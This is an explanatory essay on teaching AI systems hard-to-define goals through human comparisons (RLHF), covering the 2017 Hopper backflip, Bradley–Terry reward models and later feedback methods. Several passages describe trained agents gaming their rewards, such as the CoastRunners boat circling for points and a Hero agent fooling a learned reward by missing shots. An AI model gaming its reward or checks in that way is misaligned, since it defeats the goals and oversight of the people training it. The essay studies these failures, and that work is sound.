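# Teaching AI systems concepts that people can recognise but not define, by human comparisons

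## Concepts people recognise but cannot define

Learning from human comparisons trains an AI system towards a goal that people can judge but cannot write down as a rule. A human rater compares two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices and can then score behaviour that no rater has seen. Further training pushes the system towards behaviour with high scores. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 a team from the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, later used it to make the models' answers more helpful.

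*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the robot experiment, described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Most people can tell a clean flip from a stumble at a glance. The difficulty of specifying one depends on the form a specification has to take.

A policy is the part of a system that chooses what to do or say. A robot's policy, for example, reads positions and speeds and sets a force at each joint many times a second. A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour a number. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The policy acts, the reward function scores the result, and the training program adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. The designer conveys what they want almost entirely through the reward function, so training does not steer the policy toward anything the function leaves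 out.

### A backflip as a formula

The robot, Hopper, is a single leg in a flat, two-dimensional world. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation for the current version of the simulation, lists four body parts (torso, thigh, leg and foot) and three hinges between them. At each step the policy sets a turning force at every hinge and receives eleven numbers, including the torso's height, its angle and the speed of each joint. The goal of Hopper's usual task, hopping forward, can be written in one line: a reward for forward speed, plus a point for every step on which the robot has not fallen, minus a small penalty for large forces. Under the default settings, a torso tilt of more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, counts as a fall and ends the attempt, so a backflip would fail almost at once.

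OpenAI's researchers nevertheless wrote a reward function for the flip. In ordinary notation it reads:

reward = B × (1 + 0.3 H + 0.1 E + 0.05 S)

B is the speed at which the torso rotates backward, and H is its height. E is joint effort, the sum over the three hinges of the force at each hinge times the speed at which it is turning. E is positive when the joints push in the direction they are already moving. S is the speed at which the torso slides backward.

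Because B multiplies everything else, jumping high without rotating earns nothing, and neither does standing still. If the torso is at its starting height of 1.25 metres and rotates backward at 5 radians per second, with no joint effort and no sliding, the reward is 5 × 1.375, or about 6.9. Raising the torso by half a metre increases the reward to about 7.6. So the formula mostly rewards spinning, with modest bonuses for things that tend to accompany a flip. It has no term for completing the turn or for landing on the foot. It also has at least one presumably unintended effect: if the joints brake hard enough, the bracket turns negative and a *forward* spin earns reward.

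The formula took two hours to write and did make the robot flip, but OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip it had trained from about 900 human judgements, which took a rater less than an hour. The formula has no term for qualities like elegance. The researchers were comparing their own new method with their own hand-written alternative, using only two animations, so the comparison illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it.

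Experienced designers work in much the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had trained driving policies. All eight teams that described how they had arrived at their reward functions had written a weighted sum, then adjusted it by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove. They relied on their ability to recognise good driving, and adjusting the formula was a slow way to convey that judgement to the car. Language models now do much of this drafting. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the reward functions they write typically far surpass human-written ones, but the models arrive at them through the same loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, checking what it does and revising.

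### What "cannot be written down" can mean

Someone can write a rule for a backflip, so "cannot be written down" is too strong, but the rule fits the concept badly. It captures the main feature of a backflip and a few that usually accompany it, but misses the rest. Most hand-written reward functions have the same problem.

In other cases people apply a concept without trouble, but nobody can state a rule for it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory of knowledge on such cases. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that a description of a person's face usually fits millions of other people, yet we could pick that person out from all of them at a glance. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that gave them only one clue among others. Polanyi argued that we cannot list the details we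 rely on because we are attending to the whole.

A rule may exist even when people cannot state it. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi gave one for balancing on a bicycle: to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider steers into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No one learns to cycle by memorising this rule. A computer could use such a formula directly, but for most of what people recognise, nobody has found one.

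Other concepts have no complete rule to discover, because people settle what falls under them case by case. The standard example is the word "game" in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Board games, card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses have no single feature in common. Some are competitive and some are not, and skill and luck play different parts in them. They are connected by a network of overlapping similarities, which Wittgenstein called family resemblances. People use the word without difficulty even though nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept. Suppose someone asks you to show the children a game, and you teach them to gamble with dice. That person can reasonably object, "I didn't mean that sort of game", even if they hadn't thought of dice when they asked and only ruled it out once the case arose.

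What a system can learn depends on which of these kinds of concept it is taught. With faces, there is a fact behind people's judgements, and more examples should bring the system closer to it. With games, a system that gives every case a number has to draw a boundary that no one had drawn before. Wittgenstein wrote that he could not accept such a sharp boundary as the one he had always wanted to draw, and that the concept it defined would only be akin to his own. He thought ethics and aesthetics were the extreme case, and compared them to a picture so blurred that many different sharp outlines would fit it equally well.

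The two philosophers differ slightly on teaching. Wittgenstein did not consider examples a second-best substitute for a definition, since a definition can be misunderstood too. Polanyi stressed that pointing at examples leaves a gap which the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not say. Both descriptions fit training by comparison quite well, but Polanyi's is more worrying because a neural network may learn a different concept from the same examples than a person would.

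### When training raises the score of a poor rule

A person given a rough rule usually fills in the rest from common sense. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in whatever direction raises the reward, which can turn a small mismatch between the rule and the goal into a large one.

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training an agent with the score as its reward, which researchers assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The trained agent steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round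 the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The training had worked properly. The score was a reasonable measure of how well people raced, because people who play a racing game try to finish the race. Points tracked progress only because players had that habit, and a system that learns by trial and error starts without it.

DeepMind (2020) gave a more technical diagnosis. The targets acted as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that they depend only on the change in some measure of the current situation, such as distance along the course. The boat would then lose by going back whatever it had gained by going forward, so a full circle would earn nothing. This fix suits a race, where the final goal is easy to state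 and only the intermediate rewards were faulty, but it does not supply a goal that nobody can state.

Rewards still fail like this ten years later. The 2026 study of reward design looked at the reward functions that come with a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this was not an accident of training, the researchers hand-scripted two absurd policies, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In another task, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The only raters were two of the researchers, but this hardly matters for the humanoid tasks, where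 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were zero.

### Conveying a goal without a rule

People who cannot write a rule for the behaviour they want can still give evidence of it by demonstrating it, scoring examples, or choosing between two examples.

The most direct way to teach a system a task is to demonstrate it. The system either copies the demonstrations or infers a reward function that would explain them. OpenAI suggested demonstrations as a remedy for the boat race, since nearly everyone would steer for the finish. But someone has to be able to perform the task with the machine's body. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the backflip, pointed out that this rules out robots with many joints and a shape unlike ours. Few people could make Hopper do a backflip by controlling its three joints by hand.

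Imitation also limits what a system can achieve. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike, one of the paper's authors, compared the circling boat with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol turned the game. No human would have made that move or circled the lagoon, so a system that only copies people will do neither. A system that has learned the goal can make brilliant moves like AlphaGo's and still avoid the circling.

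Scores and comparisons require less of the person, who only has to watch. A score, say from 1 to 10, rates a single piece of behaviour. Scoring works when the rater can apply the scale consistently, so that a 6 given in the first minute means the same as a 6 given an hour later. For a comparison, the rater only has to tell which of two pieces of behaviour is better, but the choice doesn't show how much better it is. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for robot movements and for new behaviours such as the backflip.

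A mathematical argument also favours comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers rewards of the form w·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the measurable features of a behaviour ξ and w holds the unknown weight of each feature. From a demonstration ξ\*, the learner can infer that w·Φ(ξ\*) is at least as large as w·Φ(ξ′) for every alternative ξ′ with the same starting point. All weights that satisfy this condition remain possible. A comparison can rank any two behaviours, including two mediocre ones or two that start in different places, and each ranking rules out further weights. The paper proves that comparisons leave strictly less uncertainty about w than demonstrations do. However, this advantage comes from being able to rank any pair, and a rater will rank only a few hundred in an hour.

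Comparisons have a less clear lead in experiments. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained policies in ten simulated environments on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations. Several kinds did about equally well, and none was best everywhere. Demonstrations did best for a swimming robot, while judgements about whole groups of similar situations generally did best elsewhere. However, a program generated all of this feedback from known rewards, so its ratings could not drift over an afternoon as a person's might, and that drift is the main reason to prefer comparisons. The case for comparisons rests on what human raters find easy, and the direct evidence on that is mostly the experience of teams like Christiano's.

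### Leike's two assumptions

The year after the backflip experiment, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the approach into a general research agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback, then training a policy on it. They stated the agenda's assumptions openly and stressed that its success was not guaranteed.

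"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" assumes that a system can learn what users intend "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Its reasons are that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks have already learned fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a picture a cat and not a dog, from enough labelled examples. Some intentions may have no crisp formal statement, and a system could only learn those. The paper acknowledges that networks do badly on inputs unlike their training examples and on inputs altered to fool them, but describes these problems as relevant to the assumption, not contradictory to it.

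That may be too relaxed, because training a policy on a learned reward is a search for inputs that score well, and some will score well by mistake. In the 2019 interview, Leike described a case from the Atari game Hero, where players get points for shooting spiders. The policy stood close to a spider, began to fire and turned away, so that the shot missed. The learned reward scored this as if the hit were certain, and the policy could repeat the trick indefinitely. Leike's remedy was to keep the learned reward accurate as the policy changes by having people judge the newest behaviour throughout training, so that they can spot such loopholes and mark them down.

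The agenda also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike gave the example of a backflip. He could tell from a video whether a robot had done one, though he could not do one himself. If this assumption holds, people can train systems to do things that they cannot do themselves. They also do not have to solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier actions led to a good result. In the backflip example, the rater judges the landing, and the reinforcement learning algorithm has to find the joint movements that made it possible. Leike and colleagues named yes-or-no questions as an exception to the assumption, because answering one is no harder than judging the answer.

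It was still unclear how far that assumption would hold when Leike, by then at the AI company Anthropic, returned to the subject in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He wrote that people could still read and understand what models produced, and that much of the day-to-day work of correcting models depended on this. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on what the essay calls "hard fuzzy tasks", but had made little progress and could not really say why.

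## Collecting comparisons and turning them into a reward

In the 2017 experiments, a rater saw two clips of a simulated robot or a video game side by side and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better one, up for a tie, or down for "can't tell". The clips lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds on an average pair. Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on standard tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the system. Most of the raters for these tasks were contractors, who got a one- or two-sentence description of the task and a short guide with instructions to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips.

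The guide also gave rules for some close calls. For Hopper's usual task of moving forward, raters had to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and consider its height only if the robots in both clips had moved about equally far. For a robot arm reaching towards a dot, raters had to prefer a hand that stayed at a medium distance throughout to one that was close for part of the clip and far for the rest. Contractors who judged Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes. These raters were therefore partly applying written rules, which was reasonable on tasks where the researchers knew the right answer, but makes the results weaker evidence about concepts that raters can only recognise. The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves.

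### Scores against comparisons

Raters who give scores have to use the same scale as each other and keep to it over time. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a study of how to evaluate chatbots, described a comparison as "local", meaning that the rater looks at two examples and doesn't need a standard that holds across the whole set.

Researchers who collect scores often have to adjust them afterwards to put them on a single scale. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a collection of image ratings from seven sessions. The collection's creators had to run eight more experiments, in which people rated some of the images again, to make the scores comparable. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's "law of comparative judgment" (1927) avoids this problem by deriving a scale from how often people choose one item over another.

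Direct tests of comparisons against scores with human raters are small, but they mostly favour comparisons. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions fitted images. On average, the raters were faster when comparing than when scoring, and they agreed with each other more. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) found that raters judging clips of computer-generated gestures finished each page about six seconds sooner when comparing than when scoring.

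Raters can also judge answers differently when scoring them than when comparing them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for a language model's answers and separately asked raters to compare the same answers in pairs. The scores and the comparison gave different results in 58 per cent of 500 pairs. Some mismatches were mild, such as equal scores for two answers when the comparison favoured one, and they tended to involve answers of similar quality. But raters also seemed to weigh different things. In some pairs, for example, they gave the higher score to the answer with more information and chose the more accurate one when comparing the two.

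The choice between scores and comparisons affects evaluation as well as training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by a language model, and used each to select the best of several answers. When people compared answers, those selected by the comparison-trained model beat the unaided model's by 11.2 percentage points, and those selected by the score-trained model won by 5.3. When people scored answers instead, the margins were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one. Neither format is a neutral measure of what people think, and a system tends to look better when its evaluators use the format it was trained on.

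Comparisons may also be easier than scores for a neural network to learn from. To isolate this effect, Christiano and colleagues replaced the rater with a program that knew the true reward and either named the better clip or reported each clip's exact total. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied widely in size and were hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the network to get the order right. On the Atari games, where the researchers had already reduced the rewards to little more than plus or minus, neither kind of answer was consistently better. The program never made mistakes, so the advantage on the robot tasks is additional to any gain from people being more consistent when they compare.

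### Clip length and undecided raters

A still picture of Hopper upside down in mid-air could come from a good backflip or a bad fall. When Christiano and colleagues used single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, performance changed greatly, and they estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the clips' results.

Comparisons of longer clips were more useful for training the reward model, but less useful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent much of their time just working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length in that proportional range, so that raters had enough context without watching more than they needed. The right length depends on the task. In the Atari game Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback,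 and the researchers suspected that the short clips had confused the raters.

A tie and a "can't tell" look alike to the rater but have different effects. The training program records a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pushes their predicted rewards together, but it discards a "can't tell". Ties can be informative. For example, if a rater judges a fast, wobbly run and a slow, steady one equally good, the reward model learns something about how raters trade speed against steadiness.

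Many later projects lose this information. Bansal and colleagues dropped "equal" answers before fitting, and the simulated raters of Metz and colleagues skipped any pair whose rewards were nearly the same, which also made the remaining pairs easier than real ones. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes two common rating formats for language models. One is a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. The other, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, has eight points and no tie, so the rater must favour one answer. But most developers then reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected".

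### The Bradley–Terry model

A list of choices is not yet something a policy can train on. The policy needs a number for each thing it does. In the 2017 method, the reward model takes in what the robot observes and does at one moment and outputs a number for that moment. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives the clip's summed reward. If R_A and R_B are the summed rewards of clips A and B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is:

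P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability it gives depends only on the difference between the two sums. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total reward of 2.0 and clip B a total of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.731. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that a rater chooses at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random choices go to A, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708.

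Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until such predictions match the raters' choices. The cross-entropy loss measures the mismatch. For a single comparison, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln(0.708) = 0.345. If the rater picks B, it is −ln(0.292) = 1.231. If the rater declares a tie, it is the average of these two losses, 0.788, and would be lowest if the two sums were equal. The training program adds up the losses over all comparisons and repeatedly changes the network's weights a little to reduce the total.

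Disagreement among raters limits how far this loss pushes up the winners' rewards. Ignoring the 10 per cent allowance, each choice of A raises A's sum relative to B's with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the predicted chance of A. Each choice of B lowers it with a strength of P. At P = 0.731, a choice of B therefore has almost three times the effect of a choice of A, and the two effects balance when raters choose A 73.1 per cent of the time. Over many similar pairs, the size of a reward difference comes to reflect how often raters agree on which option is better.

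The allowance for random answers matters most when the model is very confident:

| R_A − R_B | Chance of A | Chance of A with 10% random answers | Loss if the rater picks B | Same loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

The allowance for errors caps the loss for one comparison at about 3. Without it, a single accidental click on an obvious pair could add as much to the loss as a dozen ordinary disagreements, and training would distort the network's other predictions to reduce that loss.

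### What comparisons leave open

Many different reward functions fit the same comparisons. Adding 5 to the reward at every moment raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them doesn't change. Comparisons of such clips therefore can't show whether standing still is worth 0 or 5. This makes no difference to a policy whose attempts all last equally long, as they did in the 2017 experiments. But if attempts can end early, a large positive constant rewards the policy for prolonging them, and a negative one rewards it for finishing quickly.

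In principle, the raters' choices determine the scale of the rewards, since doubling all the rewards in the example above would change the prediction from 0.731 to 0.881. In practice they determine it only loosely, because each pair usually gets a single answer and the size of the outputs also depends on how the researchers set up the fitting. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best, but reinforcement learning algorithms work well only with rewards of a certain size. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the reward model's outputs, shifting and rescaling them to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games.

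Comparisons of whole clips give little information about where in a clip the reward belongs. A total reward of 2.0 over twenty moments could be 0.1 for each moment, or 2.0 for one and nothing for the rest. Comparisons of other clips that share some of those moments narrow the possibilities but rarely leave only one. To address this, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added two penalties to the loss, one for large rewards and one for sudden jumps from one moment to the next. The penalties favour the smoothest rewards that explain the raters' choices, which is a reasonable guess for driving round obstacles but would be a worse one for a task where success depends on a single moment.

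A more serious gap is that comparisons don't record how much better one option is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proved that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the language model its developer would most prefer. In its example, one candidate model corrects a dangerous medical error in its answer to one question, and another improves the wording of its answers to two other questions. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2, the first model is far better, but the comparisons don't include those values.

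The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one answer is than another from how often people prefer it. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and almost everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would give both improvements the same size.

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The raters were still comparing two answers, which avoids some of the trouble with scoring single answers, and they reported that it took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The amounts therefore carry information beyond the choices, but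 this doesn't show that they are accurate, because the raters never paid anything and the model was tested against more judgements of the same kind.

Some sets of choices fit no reward function. Lambert notes that people's preferences between complicated options can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No three numbers can reproduce that cycle. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same reward, just as it would if people were indifferent between them.

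### Several reward models and the choice of pairs

A neural network can memorise a few hundred comparisons without learning what they have in common. To detect this, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37 per cent (1/e) of the comparisons and tested the reward model on them. If the loss is much higher on these held-out comparisons than on the rest, the network has been memorising. If the two losses are nearly equal, the network could probably fit the data more closely. The researchers kept the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss by adjusting a penalty on large network weights.

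The researchers also trained three reward models instead of one. Each learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. The program normalised the three outputs and averaged them to get the reward. Models trained on different samples tend to make different mistakes, so averaging reduces the effect of any one model's errors.

Such a group of models, or ensemble, can also help decide which clips to show. The program drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed, had all three models predict the rater's choice for each, and sent the rater the pairs on which their predictions differed most. Suppose the models put the chance that the rater picks A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and at 0.5 each for another. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but at least one model is badly wrong about the first, and the rater's answer can help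 correct it. All three models predict a toss-up for the second pair, so the rater's answer will probably teach them little.

On some tasks, choosing the pairs that the reward models disagreed about most did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and did not explain the failures. One plausible cause is that models disagree most about strange behaviour, which may be hard to judge or irrelevant to what the policy will eventually do. For example, three models may disagree about which of two clumsy falls is worse, even though the finished policy will do neither.

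They suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the answer instead, and Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a system that does so. Their robot asks a person to compare two possible next actions while it is working. For each possible answer, the system updates its estimate of what the person wants and predicts how well the best available action would then turn out. It averages these predictions, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the result it expects without asking. If the gain is below a threshold, the robot doesn't ask. So even when it is uncertain what the person wants, it doesn't ask if its best action would be the same whatever the answer.

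In a simulated driving task, this method scored higher with fewer questions than one that asked whenever it was uncertain. However, Myers and colleagues had trained the robot in advance on the full range of preferences the simulated drivers could have, such as different lanes, speeds and following distances. A person teaching a new concept like a backflip can't supply such a range, so the value of an answer would be much harder to estimate.

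### Concepts that depend on what came before

The 2017 reward model scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. This is enough for a single backflip, because rotating backward in the air and landing upright are each good on their own. But if the rater wants two rotations in a single jump, Hopper may have the same posture and speed halfway through the second rotation as it did halfway through the first. A reward that depends only on posture and speed gives both moments the same score, so it can reward rotation but can't depend on how many rotations Hopper has completed.

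Plain addition has another weakness, because people do not weigh all moments equally. A rater who watches a robot walk well for two seconds and then fall over will probably remember the fall. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, addressed both problems with a reward model built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. In place of a simple sum, the value of a clip is:

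R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_T r_T

Here r_t is the reward at moment t, which can depend on everything in the clip up to then. The weight w_t is the importance of that moment, and it can depend on the whole clip. As before, the two values of R go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the present moment, the formula becomes the one from 2017. The policy trains on r_t, computed from the recent past, and the weights serve only to explain the raters' choices.

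Kim and colleagues compared this model with simpler ones, using comparisons they made themselves. The difference was largest in a task where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, policies trained with the new reward model averaged 49, against 20 with one reward per moment. The task's own hand-written reward gave 59. A different network that could also use the past, but gave every moment equal weight, reached only 24, so access to the past was not enough by itself. In tasks with a robot arm, all the reward models did about equally well. The importance weights rose sharply at moments a person might have picked out, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back.

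The researchers then taught Hopper a double backflip. The policy first spent 10,000 steps exploring varied movements without human feedback. The researchers then made 100 comparisons of three-second clips in each of three rounds, with 10,000 steps of practice between rounds. After the 300 comparisons, the robot rotated twice in each jump. A policy trained with one reward per moment failed to learn the trick.

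The evidence for the double flip is a video demonstration, without a success rate. The double flip took a third as many comparisons as the single flip of 2017, but the new reward model does not account for all of the saving, because the clips were about twice as long and the policy learned by a newer method that reuses old experience. The demonstration does show that raters can convey a concept that involves counting without saying that they are counting, provided the reward model has access to what happened earlier. The difficulty of providing that access hardly arises with language models, because the reward model usually receives the question and the complete answer before it outputs a single number.

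### Asking raters for more than a choice

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, although the rater may know more. Someone who prefers one car's driving to another's can often say whether they chose it for its speed or its distance from other cars. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked raters to give that reason with each comparison by picking from seven features, including speed, position in the lane and distance to other cars. Ten students answered 20 questions with reasons and 20 without, then compared the two driving styles learned from their answers. They chose the one learned with reasons 74 per cent of the time.

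The extra question may also have made the comparisons more reliable. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated how reliably people chose the option that was better by their own standards. The estimate, a factor that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with reasons. For two options whose rewards differ by half a point, that would raise the chance of a correct choice from 69 to 94 per cent. But when the program asked for reasons, it also favoured pairs that differed in only a few features, and these may have been easier to compare.

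More recent results are mixed. Nayak and colleagues collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road vehicle, tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". They added the learned reward to a hand-written one and trained policies on the total. Three raters compared the resulting routes without knowing which policy had produced them. With the learned reward at its lower strength, raters favoured policies trained on choices alone in 33 per cent of their comparisons and policies trained with reasons in 65 per cent. However, policies trained without reasons but with penalties for large and jumpy rewards did just as well, at 68 per cent, and adding reasons to the penalties brought no further gain. In this case, the reasons apparently helped largely by making the reward steadier, which the penalties also did.

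A fixed list of reasons has a deeper limitation when nobody can define the concept, because raters can only choose features that someone has already named. A list of features for the backflip might well have left out elegance, just as the formula did. Raters can point at the good and bad parts of an example without such a list. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters highlighted passages that they liked or disliked in a language model's answers. They also ticked reasons and could add their own words. The list of reasons came from a pilot study in which other raters had explained their highlights freely.

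The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version counted as better than the one before. This turned 277 marked answers into 1,303 pairs. Marking up a pair took 455 seconds on average, only 9 per cent longer than a plain choice, because raters spent most of their time reading the answers. The researchers trained the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. In human evaluations, the version trained on the rewrites reached an Elo rating of 1,634, against 1,465 for the one trained on plain choices. At those ratings, it would win about 73 per cent of direct comparisons, though the margin of error runs from barely above half to about 80 per cent. Training on a random selection of the rewrites, no larger than the set of plain choices, still gave a rating of 1,620, so the number of pairs was not the main cause of the improvement.

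Raters agreed moderately on which answer was better, but they hardly ever marked the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that these differences need not be conflicts, because raters did not have to mark every fault and might well accept each other's marks, but they did not check whether raters would. The experiment used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how much the method would help the strongest models. According to Lambert, developers rarely use this richer feedback because it is harder to collect, and almost everyone still trains on pairs of answers marked "chosen" and "rejected".

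## Teaching a simulated robot to backflip

When the backflip experiment began, Hopper's policy was an untrained neural network that applied random forces to the joints, so the robot twitched and fell over. A rater made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. By the end of training, Hopper could repeatedly flip backward and land upright.

### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel:

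1. The policy controls Hopper in the simulator. The reward model scores each moment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. The program cuts clips of 1.5 seconds from these attempts and shows them in pairs to a rater, who picks the better one.
3. The program refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the first process switches to the updated model.

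Early clips contain no backflips, so the rater can only prefer the closer attempt, such as a fall that tips backward rather than forward. Once the reward model reflects that preference, the robot tips backward more often, and later clips contain partial rotations for the rater to compare. As the robot improves, a clip must look more like a backflip to be preferred, although the rater's idea of a backflip stays the same.

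The reward changes while the policy is learning from it, which some reinforcement learning algorithms handle badly. For the robots, the team used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy. They added a small bonus for varied actions to keep them exploring as the reward changed.

On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were made before training, using clips of the random policy. The backflip used the same settings, so that would be about 225 comparisons. After T steps of practice, the target rate of comparisons was 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000) times the initial rate, so it halved after 2 million steps and fell to a quarter after 6 million. The early comparisons give the policy a usable reward to start from, and the later ones keep that reward accurate as the robot gets into positions that no earlier clip showed.

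OpenAI estimated that Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, which the computer ran much faster than real time. The clips in 900 comparisons add up to 45 minutes, roughly 1 per cent of that. Without a reward model, a rater would have had to judge all 70 hours. That would have taken 84,000 comparisons between pairs of 1.5-second clips, or more than 90 hours of work at four seconds per comparison.

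### Three new behaviours

The team taught two other behaviours for which the simulators had no reward function. Half-Cheetah, a flat robot with a front leg and a back leg, learned to move forward on one leg. This took 800 comparisons and, again, less than an hour. In the Atari racing game Enduro, where players normally try to overtake as many cars as possible, a policy learned to drive alongside other cars. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, it stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of the game, though changes in the background confused it.

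Only these three behaviours really test whether comparisons can teach a concept that people recognise but can't define, because the other tasks in the experiment already had reward functions and written criteria for raters.

Even some of the new behaviours could be defined. Under the contractors' guide, raters of the unusual version of Enduro were to mark down both passing other cars and being passed. Turning that rule into a program that reads the screen would take some work, but the concept is clear. OpenAI also wrote a formula for the backflip. But nobody had written down what makes a flip, or a run on one leg, look right.

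The evidence that training worked consists of videos. Members of the team set the goals, judged the clips and decided from the resulting behaviour that training had succeeded. They reported no success rates for the new behaviours and did not ask outside raters whether they agreed. This matters less for a backflip than for most concepts, since anyone who watches the video can see that the robot flips. It matters more for elegance, where two viewers might well disagree. It also matters more for the claim that people without technical training can teach new behaviours, because the only teachers were AI researchers.

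### Tasks with a known reward

On the standard tasks, the researchers could score the trained policies on the true reward, which they had hidden from the system.

The researchers first had to remove some hints. In Hopper's task, an attempt usually ends when the robot falls, which reveals that falling is bad. The researchers let attempts continue after a fall and added a penalty for falling to the true reward instead, so the system had to learn about the penalty from comparisons. They blacked out the score in the Atari games and the speedometer in Enduro. They also dropped the robots' usual penalty for large forces, because a rater watching a clip can't see forces.

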